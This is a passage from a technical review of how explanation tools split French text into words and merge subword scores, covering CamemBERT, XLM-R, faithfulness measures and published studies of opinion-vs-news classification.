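SHAP can use units other than CamemBERT's pieces. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker accepts any tokeniser that returns its output in a certain format, including the position of each unit. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* offers a simple one based on the pattern \W, which matches any character except a letter, a digit or an underscore. The pattern therefore matches apostrophes and hyphens as well as spaces, although the tutorial calls this a whitespace tokeniser.

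The pattern splits the test sentence into "J", "aime", "le" and "camembert". In the code reproduced in the Chinese notes, each unit extends to the start of the next one, so hiding "J" also hides the apostrophe. The first two units therefore match the linguistic words "J'" and "aime". This match is accidental, since the same pattern breaks up "aujourd'hui". An analyst could replace the pattern with a French tokeniser such as thjbdvlt's quelquhui, using a small program to convert its output to the required format.

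LIME's splitter may also cut at apostrophes, but this is unconfirmed. The splitting expression in the installed version would show whether it does. If the default is a pattern like \W, "J" and "aime" get separate coefficients, and the apostrophe belongs to neither. Either way, LIME needs no merging rule, because it removes its own units from the text and the model's tokeniser then splits what remains.

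Splitting at spaces would instead keep "J'aime" whole. An example from shapiq, a library for Shapley values, splits its sentence this way and treats each word as a player, but it also refers to hiding tokens. Its sentence, "I really loved this amazing film", has six common words that an English tokeniser probably keeps whole, so it has as many pieces as words. The French sentence has four written words and eight pieces. Before using the example as a template, an analyst should check that the program has as many scores as labels.

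### Captum and Inseq

Captum is a general explanation library for models written in PyTorch, the software behind most Hugging Face models. Poché and colleagues compare it with their own library and mark it as having no setting for words or sentences. An analyst who applied Captum's integrated gradients to CamemBERT's vectors would get separate scores for "J", the apostrophe and "aime", and would have to write code to combine them.

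Two studies of English models used Captum in this way, then merged the pieces' scores by different rules. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) kept the score furthest from zero, while *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) used the mean for the words shown to readers. Readers therefore cannot tell from a mention of Captum alone how a paper calculated its word scores.

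Inseq is a library for text generation. Poché and colleagues list it as supporting neither classification nor a choice of unit, so it is a poor fit for a CamemBERT classifier. Captum and Inseq may still have a separate function for merging subwords into words, even without a general setting for choosing the unit, so the current versions are worth checking.

The table shows the results for "J'aime". "Probably" marks those that depend on an inference about the code.

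| Tool | Unit scored | Word boundary | Merging rule | "J'aime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face word indices | None, labels only | Probably spaces | None | Probably one word |
| Interpreto, default | Word | Probably the tokeniser's indices | Needed for gradient methods | Probably one score |
| SHAP with CamemBERT's tokeniser | Piece | None | None, but groups share scores | Three scores |
| SHAP with the pattern \W | Run of letters or digits | Any other character | None | Two scores |
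| LIME, default | Probably a run of letters or digits | Probably any other character | None | Probably two scores |
| shapiq example | Described as a word | Spaces | None | One label |
| Captum | Piece | None | Left to the analyst | Three scores |
| Inseq | Piece | None | No general setting | No classification |

### How deletion changes the neighbouring words

Methods such as LIME and occlusion can delete a word from the text and run the tokeniser again. This is harmless for most words because CamemBERT splits a written word the same way in every sentence, so deleting one written word leaves the pieces of the others unchanged and only shifts their positions. Problems arise when the deleted unit is part of a written word, such as an elided function word, a pronoun joined by a hyphen, or a bracket.

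| Original text | Deleted | Text that remains | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| J'aime | J' | aime | The verb now begins with ▁ |
| J'aime | J | 'aime | The apostrophe now begins with ▁ |
| (sirop) | ( | sirop) | The fragments of "sirop" become one piece |
| l'école est fermée | école and the next space | l'est fermée | "est" loses its ▁ |

Deleting "J'" from "J'aime" also changes the verb's piece from "aime" to "▁aime", which has a separate vector. Deleting the bracket before "sirop" probably replaces several fragments of the word with the single piece that TeDataPro found in the vocabulary. An occlusion program would attribute the whole change in the prediction to the bracket, although much of it might come from the new tokenisation of "sirop".

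The deletion in the last row also changes the French. "L'école est fermée" means "the school is closed". Removing "école" and the following space leaves "l'est fermée", where "l'est" looks like "the east". If the program keeps the space, the text becomes "l' est fermée", which leaves the article without a noun but doesn't create a new word.

An analyst can measure the effect of re-tokenisation by hiding the word in two ways. The first splits the text once and replaces the word's pieces with blank markers, which keeps the neighbouring pieces fixed. The second deletes the word from the text and splits the rest again. If F(x) is the output for the original text, then:

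F(x) − F(deleted) = [F(x) − F(masked)] + [F(masked) − F(deleted)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "J'aime le camembert !" a positive probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.70 when "J'" is deleted, but only to 0.86 when blank markers replace it and the verb keeps its original piece. The pronoun's measured effect is therefore 0.20 with deletion and 0.04 with markers. The 0.16 difference reflects the new piece for "aime", the shifted positions and any influence of the markers themselves. No published measurement of this kind for CamemBERT seems to exist.

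The libraries also differ in how they hide words. According to SHAP's documentation, its masker outputs text by default. In the Chinese notes, the program writes blank markers into the sentence, then tokenises the result. With "J'" hidden, "aime" would come directly after a marker. If CamemBERT's tokeniser treats "aime" as the start of a new stretch of text, it adds a space before the verb and changes its piece. The masker can also return piece numbers, which should prevent this change if the prediction function accepts them. Poché and colleagues report that Interpreto's methods of this kind usually alter piece numbers, so hiding "J'" in Interpreto should leave "aime" unchanged.

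### Three merging rules in published studies

Published studies merge subword pieces into words by different rules and for different reasons. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compares two English classifiers, at least one of them a RoBERTa model, that label sentences from news articles as biased or neutral. Ghosh computed SHAP scores for 237 sentences with the first classifier and 212 with the second, grouped the pieces into words using the tokenisers' boundary markers and the original text, and added up each word's scores. Ghosh's stated reason for summing is that it preserves the additive property of Shapley values.

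That reason is sound, but it applies to the scores as the library returns them, including any shares from unfinished groups. Ghosh ranks words across the sentences by their average absolute score. Words near the top include "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "antisemitic", which are clearly loaded but also rare enough that a RoBERTa tokeniser may split them. If SHAP shared some group scores equally among pieces, words split into more pieces would have gained an advantage in the ranking. Repeating the ranking with a larger evaluation limit would show whether this happened.

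For a reader study, Zafar and colleagues merged pieces such as "ai", "lm" and "ents" into "ailments" and gave the word the mean of the pieces' scores, although their own argument supports adding them. They compared explanations based on tokens with explanations based on sentences, using English BERT-style models. They scored a sentence either by adding up its token scores or by having SHAP hide whole sentences from the start. They justify the addition by the fact that SHAP and integrated gradients produce scores with a fixed total, and the same reasoning holds for the pieces of a word.

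The study highlighted the top-scoring words for readers until they made up 10 per cent of the text. Scoring each word by the mean of its pieces' scores, rather than the sum, made words with several pieces less likely to be highlighted. Comparing highlighted words with highlighted sentences therefore also meant comparing two ways of combining scores.

The same paper gives some evidence for scoring larger units directly. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and measured how far the top quarter of units overlapped between runs. For BERT on film reviews, the median overlap was 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens when SHAP hid whole sentences. When SHAP hid tokens and the program added up their scores, the overlap was 5 points lower for sentences than for tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 12 points higher and 17 points lower. Hiding whole units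 leaves far fewer combinations to sample, which probably explains the gain. The gain would presumably be smaller for French words, because a word contains fewer tokens than a sentence.

Sinha and colleagues replaced words in English texts with near-synonyms that left the prediction unchanged, and measured how much the explanation changed. A replacement could have more pieces than the original word, which made the two lists of scores different lengths, so they merged the piece scores into one score per word. They tried the mean of each word's piece scores, and then the piece score with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign. They chose the second rule because scores with opposite signs offset each other in a mean.

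With the signed maximum, a small change in the score of one piece can reverse the apparent role of the whole word, which matters in a study of fragile explanations. Suppose the two pieces of a word score 0.50 and −0.45. The word scores 0.50 by the signed maximum, 0.05 by the sum and 0.025 by the mean. If the second piece changes to −0.52, the word's score becomes −0.52 by the signed maximum, while the sum and the mean move only to −0.02 and −0.01. Sinha and colleagues report that the rank correlation between explanations fell by more than 20 per cent after they changed fewer than 10 per cent of the words, and the merging rule could have contributed to that fall. With integrated gradients, the near-zero sum is also the correct total for the word, even if it looks unhelpful in a display.

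Sinha and colleagues' rule for finding words cannot be used unchanged on CamemBERT. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they joined every piece that began with two hash signs to the piece before it. CamemBERT instead puts ▁ on pieces that begin a written word. A program that searched the test sentence for hash signs would find none and return eight separate "words". A program that treated ▁ as marking a continuation would produce "aime le ca", "member" and "t !".

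### A procedure for practitioners

A word-level explanation always depends on some choices, but an analyst can state them and test whether they affect the result. The following procedure needs only the classifier, its tokeniser and a few extra runs.

1. State what counts as a word. For most French texts, linguistic words with the apostrophe attached to the word before it are a sensible choice, because they separate "n'" from "aime" and "l'" from "école". Use character positions to match these words to the pieces, and say what happens to punctuation. Where one piece covers two words, as with "du", report one score for both.

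2. State the merging rule, the attribution method and the version of the library. With integrated gradients or SHAP, the sum is the natural first choice because it preserves the total. If the method hid whole words from the start, say so, since there was nothing to merge.

3. Show the pieces of the leading words and their scores, at least in a note under the display. A reader can then see whether "camembert" ranks high because of one piece or all three, whether an apostrophe supplied most of the score for "l'", and whether several neighbouring pieces have suspiciously identical scores.

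4. Repeat the ranking with a second rule, such as the mean or the signed maximum, without recomputing the piece scores. If the same words lead under both rules, the choice hardly matters for that text. If the order changes, report both rankings and avoid naming a single most important word. Where an elision is involved, repeat the ranking with written words as well.

5. Remove each leading word whole and run the classifier again. Split the text once and replace all the word's pieces with blank markers, so that its neighbours stay the same, and then compare the result with deleting the word from the text. As a control, remove a low-ranked word with the same number of pieces. If masking "camembert" changes the prediction no more than masking the control word does, the high score is not enough to claim that the classifier needed "camembert". Another word may have supplied the same evidence,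 which the analyst can test by removing both together.

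## Experiments that compare tokenisers

Masking a word and running the classifier again tests one explanation of one text. Testing whether a tokeniser makes explanations more or less faithful in general requires many texts and at least two models that split them differently. The most relevant experiment on French is in Zhao and Aletras (2024), *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. They found large differences in faithfulness between monolingual models and models trained on about a hundred languages, and suggested that the tokenisers cause much of the difference. They did not test CamemBERT, and the evidence about tokenisers is weaker than it appears from their headline correlations.

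### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Zhao and Aletras used two deletion tests. Both start from the highest-scoring pieces of a text, which together form the rationale. The sufficiency test keeps only the rationale and measures how much of the model's confidence in its original prediction remains. The comprehensiveness test removes the rationale and measures how far the confidence falls. If p(X) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text X, R is the rationale and 0 is an input of zeros, then:

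S(R) = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(R))

sufficiency = [S(R) − S(0)] / [1 − S(0)]

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(X) − p(X without R)) / [1 − S(0)]

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the full text, 0.50 to an input of zeros, 0.80 to the rationale alone, and 0.70 to the text without the rationale. Then S(R) is 0.90 and S(0) is 0.60. Sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

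Zhao and Aletras averaged each measure over rationales containing 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the pieces, using shorter rationales for very long texts. They then divided this average by the value for randomly assigned scores. If random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.40 in the example, the ratio would be 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the explanation did no better than chance. The figures for both measures in the rest of the French comparison are these ratios.

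### Four models on French texts

For each of five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi), Zhao and Aletras compared a monolingual BERT with multilingual BERT (mBERT), and a monolingual RoBERTa with XLM-R. They used three tasks per language, which for French were sentiment analysis of product reviews, paraphrase recognition (PAWS-X) and natural language inference (XNLI). They tested five attribution methods: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input.

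The table gives the French averages over the three tasks and, for the two faithfulness measures, over the five methods.

| Model | Pieces per word | Split ratio | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.345 | 21.1% | 1.242 | 1.510 | 82.2% |
| XLM-R | 1.531 | 32.5% | 1.049 | 1.055 | 85.1% |
| French BERT | 1.456 | 13.4% | 1.047 | 1.057 | 82.5% |
| mBERT | 1.461 | 13.9% | 1.130 | 1.259 | 84.4% |

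XLM-R splits a third of the words, and French RoBERTa splits about a fifth. Removing the top-scoring pieces hurt French RoBERTa's predictions 51 per cent more than removing random pieces did, but hurt XLM-R's only about 5 per cent more. XLM-R was still the more accurate classifier, so its low figure does not simply reflect poor performance on French.

Comprehensiveness can differ between models even when their tokenisers split words about equally finely on average. French BERT and mBERT have almost the same fertility and split ratio, yet their comprehensiveness differs by 0.20, nearly half the gap between French RoBERTa and XLM-R. The two BERT models were trained on different texts, and French BERT distinguishes capital letters while the chosen version of mBERT does not. Either difference could matter, as could where each tokeniser cuts words, which the averages don't measure.

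French RoBERTa is also an imperfect stand-in for CamemBERT. It is a ClassCat model with 50,000 pieces built by BPE, whereas CamemBERT has 32,000 and almost certainly uses Unigram. CamemBERT therefore shares its language with French RoBERTa but its tokenisation algorithm with XLM-R, so the comparison gives no direct way to predict CamemBERT's score.

### Six points in two groups

To test whether splitting explains the gaps, Zhao and Aletras subtracted the fertility of each monolingual model from that of its multilingual counterpart, and correlated the result with the corresponding difference in faithfulness. The correlation was −0.86 for sufficiency and −0.91 for comprehensiveness. The more finely a multilingual model splits words compared with its monolingual counterpart, the less faithful its explanations appear to be by comparison.

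Each correlation rests on six points, one for the BERT comparison and one for the RoBERTa comparison in English, Spanish and French. In the three BERT comparisons, the fertility differences are between 0.005 and 0.086, and the multilingual model's explanations are more faithful. In the three RoBERTa comparisons, the differences are between 0.119 and 0.195, and the multilingual model's explanations are less faithful. Two groups separated like this produce a strong correlation whatever the reason for the separation. The groups also differ in relative model size and tokenisation. XLM-R has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as its monolingual counterparts, while mBERT can have as little as 1.5 times as many. All the BERT models use WordPiece, but XLM-R and the monolingual RoBERTas use different tokenisation algorithms. Among the three BERT points alone, the correlation with sufficiency is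 positive, at about 0.6, though three points cannot establish a trend.

The definition of a word may differ between the two groups of models. For the RoBERTa-style models, Zhao and Aletras recognise a word fragment by its missing space marker, so the "aime" of "j'aime" would count as a fragment. A BERT tokeniser separates the apostrophe first, so "aime" would count as a whole word. Elisions and punctuation could therefore explain part of the fertility gap between the two groups.

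Zhao and Aletras left out Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and Hindi, where they saw no substantial difference in faithfulness. Leaving out Hindi for that reason makes the effect look stronger. The Hindi RoBERTa produces 3.67 pieces per word, against 1.52 for XLM-R. If fine splitting made explanations less faithful, XLM-R should do much better on Hindi, but its comprehensiveness was 0.02 lower. Adding the two Hindi comparisons to the six points brings the correlations down to about −0.10 for sufficiency and −0.14 for comprehensiveness. These figures are also unreliable, because the Hindi RoBERTa is so extreme that it largely determines them.

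The French results also run against the hypothesis when they are separated by task. Averaged over the five methods, comprehensiveness was as follows.

| French task | Extra pieces per word in XLM-R | French RoBERTa | XLM-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.14 | 2.07 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| XNLI | 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| PAWS-X | 0.22 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.07 |

The gap is largest on the task where the two tokenisers differ least, so the task itself probably matters more than the difference in tokenisation. A few words can determine whether a review is positive, so removing them can greatly harm the model's prediction, while recognising a paraphrase requires comparing two whole sentences. The review task also had only 2,000 training examples, compared with 49,400 for PAWS-X and 393,000 for XNLI.

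Anyone checking these calculations will find some errors in the paper. The "RoBERTa" and "BERT" headings in the table of fertility differences are swapped in both the published version and the preprint by Zhao and Aletras. The counts for each task in the appendix show which heading belongs to which block. The table also uses the faithfulness gaps of the larger XLM-R, although Zhao and Aletras describe them as those of the base model. This makes little difference, since the base model's gaps give correlations of −0.83 and −0.94. In one sentence of the main text, Zhao and Aletras write that multilingual models produce more faithful explanations when the fertility difference exceeds 0.1. The data support the opposite claim, which appears in the appendix.

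### Giving XLM-R a French tokeniser

In a more direct experiment in the same paper, Zhao and Aletras used a method called FOCUS to replace XLM-R's tokeniser with French RoBERTa's while keeping XLM-R's layers. Pieces that occur in both vocabularies keep their XLM-R vectors. Each new piece gets a weighted average of the vectors of similar shared pieces, with the similarities taken from a separate set of French word vectors. Zhao and Aletras also tested an English RoBERTa adapted to French with a related method, WECHSEL.

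The table shows comprehensiveness on French for four of the methods, with the average of all five in the last column.

| Model | Attention | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | DeepLift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.573 | 1.267 | 1.667 | 1.476 | 1.510 |
| English RoBERTa adapted to French | 1.305 | 1.321 | 1.474 | 1.309 | 1.345 |
| XLM-R with the French tokeniser | 1.394 | 1.266 | 1.435 | 1.353 | 1.370 |
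| XLM-R unchanged | 1.087 | 1.035 | 1.069 | 1.001 | 1.055 |

With integrated gradients, the French tokeniser raised XLM-R's comprehensiveness from 1.069 to 1.435, which closed 61 per cent of the gap to French RoBERTa. The average over the five methods was 69 per cent. This is much better evidence than the correlations, because the two versions of XLM-R started fine-tuning with identical layers. It suggests that a model's vocabulary, or something that changes with it, has a substantial effect on this measure.

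Changing the tokeniser also changes the model's vectors, and this is the main other difference. XLM-R learned its original vectors during long pre-training, but many of the replacements are estimates. Zhao and Aletras report no accuracy for the model with the new tokeniser, so it is unclear how well it still handled French. A model with poorer vectors might rely on a few obvious words and ignore subtler evidence. Removing those words would then change its predictions more, so comprehensiveness would rise because the model had become cruder. A useful control would keep XLM-R's own tokeniser and replace a similar share of its vectors with estimates. If comprehensiveness rose by as much, the way the tokeniser splits words could not be the cause.

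The new tokeniser also affects the model's size. XLM-R's 250,000 vectors of 768 numbers make up about 192 million of its 278 million parameters. With 50,000 vectors, it would have about 124 million parameters, the same as French RoBERTa. The paper also concludes that larger multilingual models have less faithful explanations. Nearly all the extra size in the base version of XLM-R is vocabulary, however, so comparing it with French RoBERTa cannot separate the effect of size from that of the tokeniser.

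XLM-R large is a better test of the effect of model size, because it has 24 layers to the base model's 12 but uses the same tokeniser. Across the five languages, the average gap in sufficiency rose from 0.100 with the base model to 0.186 with the large one, while the average gap in comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.197. Sufficiency can therefore change considerably when the tokeniser stays the same. The comprehensiveness result fits the tokeniser hypothesis better, since the gap changed little with model size.

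Two further details limit the conclusion. Zhao and Aletras report only the altered XLM-R's average results over the three French tasks, so the improvement may come mainly from the product reviews, where the original gap was largest. They also took the adapted English RoBERTa ready-made from WECHSEL's developers. They describe its tokeniser as French RoBERTa's, but a model from another team may well have its own tokeniser, so anyone repeating the experiment should compare the two vocabularies.

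### The length of a rationale

The test itself could cause part of the gap. A rationale contains a set percentage of the text's pieces, and a fragment counts as much as a whole word. Suppose a model classifies a 20-word text on the basis of the word "infarctus". If the tokeniser keeps every word whole, a 10 per cent rationale has two pieces and can hold "infarctus" and one other word. If the tokeniser splits only "infarctus", into four pieces, the text has 23 pieces and the rationale still has two, so it can cover at most two of the word's four pieces. The model may recognise the word from the remaining two, in which case removing the rationale barely changes the prediction. The comprehensiveness score is then low even if the attribution method correctly identified "infarctus" as the decisive word.

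A 20 per cent rationale would have room for all four fragments, so this kind of artefact should shrink as rationales get longer. Some of the gaps do shrink. For the French BERT models, the difference in sufficiency fell from 0.129 with 10 per cent rationales to 0.036 with 50 per cent rationales. However, those two tokeniser vocabularies split French about equally finely on average, so fine splitting is unlikely to be the whole reason. Choosing the rationale as a percentage of whole words would remove the artefact, but nobody seems to have repeated the French comparison that way.

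The same arithmetic may explain a pattern that Zhao and Aletras noticed in individual rationales: those of multilingual models more often contained pronouns, prepositions and articles, while those of monolingual models more often contained nouns and adjectives. Zhao and Aletras give no counts, and suspect that the cause is monolingual models being more specialised in their language. But common function words usually stay whole, while longer nouns and adjectives are usually split. Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" (unpleasant) as one piece, whereas mBERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". If the adjective's importance is spread over three fragments, each may rank below a whole preposition, although their sum would rank above it. For CamemBERT, a list of top pieces could therefore be full of "de" and "le" even if a list of top words built from the same scores was not.

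Zhao and Aletras also used "soft" versions of both measures, which avoid a fixed rationale length by disturbing every piece in proportion to its score. The gap between French RoBERTa and XLM-R almost disappears on these versions. Soft sufficiency was 1.087 for French RoBERTa and 1.083 for XLM-R, and soft comprehensiveness was 1.095 and 1.099. The tokeniser may affect which pieces are included in a short rationale but have little effect on the scores as a whole. The soft measures may also be too insensitive to detect a difference. With integrated gradients, for instance, all four models in the transplant experiment had a soft comprehensiveness between 1.099 and 1.102.

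The ordinary deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can also distinguish poorly between attribution methods. On English sentences, Zaman and Belinkov found that the standard deviation across methods was 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for their own test based on translations.

### GPT-2, Llama and French film reviews

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue that tokenisation alone does not explain how faithfulness varies between languages. They tested seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on English and six other languages. The French texts were film reviews.

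Their main measure is the win rate. For each text, the program keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the pieces, deletes the rest and measures how much of the prediction remains. This is the same calculation as normalised sufficiency, except for the treatment of negative differences. The program then repeats it with 50 random sets of the same number of pieces. The explanation beats a random set if its pieces preserve more of the prediction, and the win rate is the share of sets it beats, averaged over the texts. In their English example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". If it beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate for that text is 92 per cent. An explanation with no information about the model should have a win rate of about 50 per cent.

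GPT-2's win rate on French was 15.8 per cent. Its highest-scoring pieces beat only about 8 of the 50 random sets, so keeping random pieces usually preserved the prediction better. On Hindi, the win rate was 66 per cent. GPT-2's tokeniser, made for English, uses 1.8 times as many pieces per character for French as for English, and 8.1 times as many for Hindi. If fine splitting were the main cause of unfaithful explanations, Hindi should have had the lower win rate.

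The contrast is less secure than it looks. The French figure is for attention and the Hindi one for gradients, although this makes little difference, since attention reached 65.4 per cent on Hindi. More seriously, a second table by Basu and Chakraborty, on rationales of different lengths, gives GPT-2 a win rate of 49.0 per cent on French with the same method and length. They do not explain the discrepancy. The results also depend on the choice of texts. GPT-2 reached 37.6 per cent on English film reviews machine-translated into French. For German, switching from native to translated texts lowered its win rate from 52.4 to 34.1 per cent, so German was ahead of French on native texts but behind it on translated ones.

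GPT-2 may also have been poor at classifying the reviews. In a separate test with English reviews and the standard prompt, it classified 52 per cent correctly, little better than guessing between two classes. In Hindi, its pieces are often smaller than a letter, so a high win rate is weak evidence that an explanation would identify the right words.

Basu and Chakraborty report the same ratio of French to English pieces, 1.3, for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. On the same French reviews, attention had a win rate of 80.8 per cent with Llama 3.1 and 44.9 per cent with Llama 3.2. The models differ in size, and only the smaller one was trained to follow instructions. The language, the reviews and the fineness of the splitting were the same, so something else must account for most of this 36-point difference. The tokeniser may still have an effect, and Basu and Chakraborty count it as one factor among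 several.

They also show that the method of removing pieces can change the result. When they replaced the unwanted pieces with pieces from other texts instead of deleting them, DeepSeek's win rate on French fell from 67.2 to 54.4 per cent, or from "faithful" to "near-random" in their classification. Llama 3.1's win rate hardly changed. Comparing two tokenisers with only one removal method could therefore be misleading, especially since deletion can change how CamemBERT splits the neighbouring words.

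All seven of these models are decoders. In an appendix, Basu and Chakraborty report results for one encoder, English BERT. On short film reviews, LIME beat randomly chosen pieces by a statistically significant margin in 11.4 per cent of cases, while attention, gradients and integrated gradients never did. On long reviews, gradients did so in 57.4 per cent of cases and LIME in none. Short texts have few pieces to choose from, which probably makes it harder for any explanation to beat a random choice. A comparison of tokenisers on single French sentences would have the same problem.

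### The same sentence in French and English

Zaman and Belinkov's translation test compares the rankings of matching words in two languages, without deleting any words. An alignment program finds the matches. Where several words corresponded to one English word, they added up the scores of those words. In their German example, the sum of the scores for "20" and "Uhr" is compared with the score for "8pm". With random alignments, the correlation between the rankings dropped to nearly zero, so the test depends on matching the right words.

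Averaged over all methods and settings, the correlation with English was 0.40 for French, close to Spanish (0.41), German (0.38) and Bulgarian (0.36). It was lower for Swahili (0.27), Urdu (0.25) and Thai (0.14). Correlations tended to be higher for languages on which the models classified sentences more accurately, and this relationship was strong across the seven languages (0.83). Zaman and Belinkov conclude that poor coverage of a language leads to less faithful explanations. A multilingual tokeniser also tends to have fewer pieces for poorly covered languages, so word splitting might contribute, but they did not measure it.

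Their results for mBERT and XLM-R show how much a comparison between two models can depend on the attribution method. With gradient times input and the L2 norm, the average correlation was 0.71 for mBERT and 0.73 for XLM-R. With Shapley values, it was 0.37 and 0.08, and with occlusion, 0.23 and 0.07. Zhao and Aletras counted 1.32 pieces per English word for XLM-R's tokeniser and 1.18 for mBERT's, so hiding one piece at a time may have had too little effect on XLM-R to give stable scores. This would fit the idea that pieces can stand in for one another, but the two models also differ in their training data and design.

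An attribution method can also have biases, such as favouring particular pieces or the beginning of a text. A different tokeniser changes the pieces and their positions, so these biases could change an explanation even if the model still relied on the same words. Using several attribution methods, as Zaman and Belinkov did, makes such changes easier to notice.

### Testing CamemBERT directly

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of CamemBERT's tokeniser on its explanations, or the effect of the rule that merges subword scores into word scores. Testing the merging rule would take little compute because it requires no training. A researcher could compute the subword scores once for a few hundred classified French texts, merge them by sum, mean and maximum, and then remove the same number of whole words in the order each method ranks them. The researcher could compare the results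 with those from removing random words with similar numbers of subwords, to keep long words from distorting the test.

Testing the tokeniser is harder, since CamemBERT's layers and vectors are adapted to one way of splitting each word. A partial test would be to keep the vocabulary but force a different split, for example by giving the model "camembert" in two or five pieces instead of its usual three. Busigin and Pinter did something similar with Llama 2 to study how it assembles words. If CamemBERT's prediction stayed the same but the word's summed score changed, the split would have altered the explanation. The researcher would have to exclude texts where the unfamiliar split changed the prediction. Punctuation allows a more natural test, because a bracket directly before "sirop" changes how the word is split but not the word itself.

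A full test would need models that differ only in their tokenisers from the start of pre-training, as Labrak and colleagues' French medical models do. If those models are available, computing word-level explanations for the same clinical texts with each of them would separate the tokeniser's effect from the effects of language, model size and training data, which none of the comparisons between French RoBERTa and XLM-R can do.

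## CamemBERT's explanations of French news, and how readers see importance

A group at the Université catholique de Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium has probably published more explanations of CamemBERT's decisions than anyone else. The group fine-tuned the model to separate opinion articles from news, explained the results with LRP, and later compared the explanations with passages that readers had marked. They never varied the tokeniser or the rule for merging subword pieces into words, but their studies cover many articles and hundreds of training runs, so one can still ask which findings depend on that rule.

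### Opinion and news in the Belgian press

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, used 10,000 articles from the website of RTBF, Belgium's French-speaking public broadcaster. Half were opinion pieces, such as editorials and columns, and half were news. They trained on 8,000 articles and tested on 1,000. For comparison, they built a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 19 text features, including the share of adjectives, first-person pronouns, quotation marks and long words.

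The best CamemBERT model classified 96.6 per cent of the test articles correctly, against 88.9 per cent for the feature-based model. On 1,000 articles from *Le Soir*, a newspaper not used to train either model, the figures were 90.5 and 76.8 per cent. Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon (2024), in *Automated text classification of opinion vs. news French press articles*, trained both kinds of model on Belgian articles and tested them on articles from Quebec. CamemBERT again did better, so it had evidently learned more than the style of one newsroom.

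Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, a UCLouvain master's thesis, reports that an earlier classifier had also learned a shortcut, giving great importance to the marker that ends the input. Opinion articles in the RTBF collection average 705 tokens and news articles 360, while CamemBERT accepts only 512 pieces. Texts of one class often exceeded this limit and stopped abruptly, so the marker indicated their length. The team cleaned the collection to remove such clues. A display that showed only words would have hidden the problem, because the end marker is not part of any word.

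All these explanations use the LRP variant by Chefer and colleagues, which Bogaert adapted to CamemBERT. Its scores are never negative and have no fixed total, so the usual argument for summing the scores of a word's subword pieces does not apply.

### "The average of the sum"

Bogaert and colleagues explain in a footnote that, to get one value per readable word, they joined the pieces and computed "the average of the sum of their attention values". The French original, *Sensibilité des explications à l'aléa des grands modèles de langage* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024), has the same wording, "la moyenne de la somme", so the translation did not introduce the ambiguity.

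The phrase most naturally describes an ordinary mean, which is the sum of the scores of a word's pieces divided by the number of pieces. Taken literally, however, it would describe a sum, because the average of a single number is that number. The averaging could also come later, since the team ranked words by their average score over many articles, and someone might describe this as averaging the sums. The final ranking would then favour words with many pieces, as any sum of non-negative scores does.

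The word "selon" (according to), kept whole, could rank above the four-piece "séquentielles" when the scores of a word's pieces are averaged, but below it when they are summed. A journalist would conclude from the first ranking that the model relies on mentions of sources, and from the second that it relies on technical vocabulary.

Loncour states plainly that if a word has several tokens, the program takes the mean of their scores. This is good evidence for the first reading because the thesis used the code that Bogaert had adapted to CamemBERT, was supervised by François-Xavier Standaert, a co-author of the footnote, and had Bogaert as one of its readers. The code for merging may still have changed between the two studies.

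The team's other papers don't give the rule for merging token scores into word scores. Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, call their explanations "word-level" without giving a formula. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, write that LRP gives one value per token and therefore n values for a text of n words, which skips the merging step. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), who compare models and readers in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, also arrange scores by word without giving a merging formula. Their paper links to a public code repository, which is the place to look for the rule before reusing the scores.

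### What the team counted as a word

The word boundaries are less clear than the formula. Loncour illustrates merging with the English sentence "I am Jimmie.", which RoBERTa's tokeniser splits into "I", "am", "Jim", "mie" and a full stop. The example merges the last three, which have invented scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, into one unit, "Jimmie.". Counting the full stop as part of the word lowers the word's score from 0.5 to 0.4. The example splits the sentence at spaces, which in French would make "J'aime" one word and average the scores of the pronoun, the apostrophe and the verb.

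The CamemBERT results look different. Bogaert and colleagues publish the 50 words with the highest average scores for each class. "Aujourd'hui" (today), "a-t-il" and "a-t-elle" (did he, did she) appear as single units, which is consistent with splitting at spaces. But the list also includes "AFP", the French news agency, which normally appears in news articles as "l'AFP", and nouns such as "aéroport" (airport) and "ordinateur" (computer), which often follow "l'". Bogaert and colleagues also describe highlighted commas and full stops in individual news articles, and these have no space before them. The program therefore probably separated elided articles and punctuation, at least for these results, while keeping "aujourd'hui" and "a-t-il" whole. A French tokeniser with a list of exceptions could do this, but none is named in the paper.

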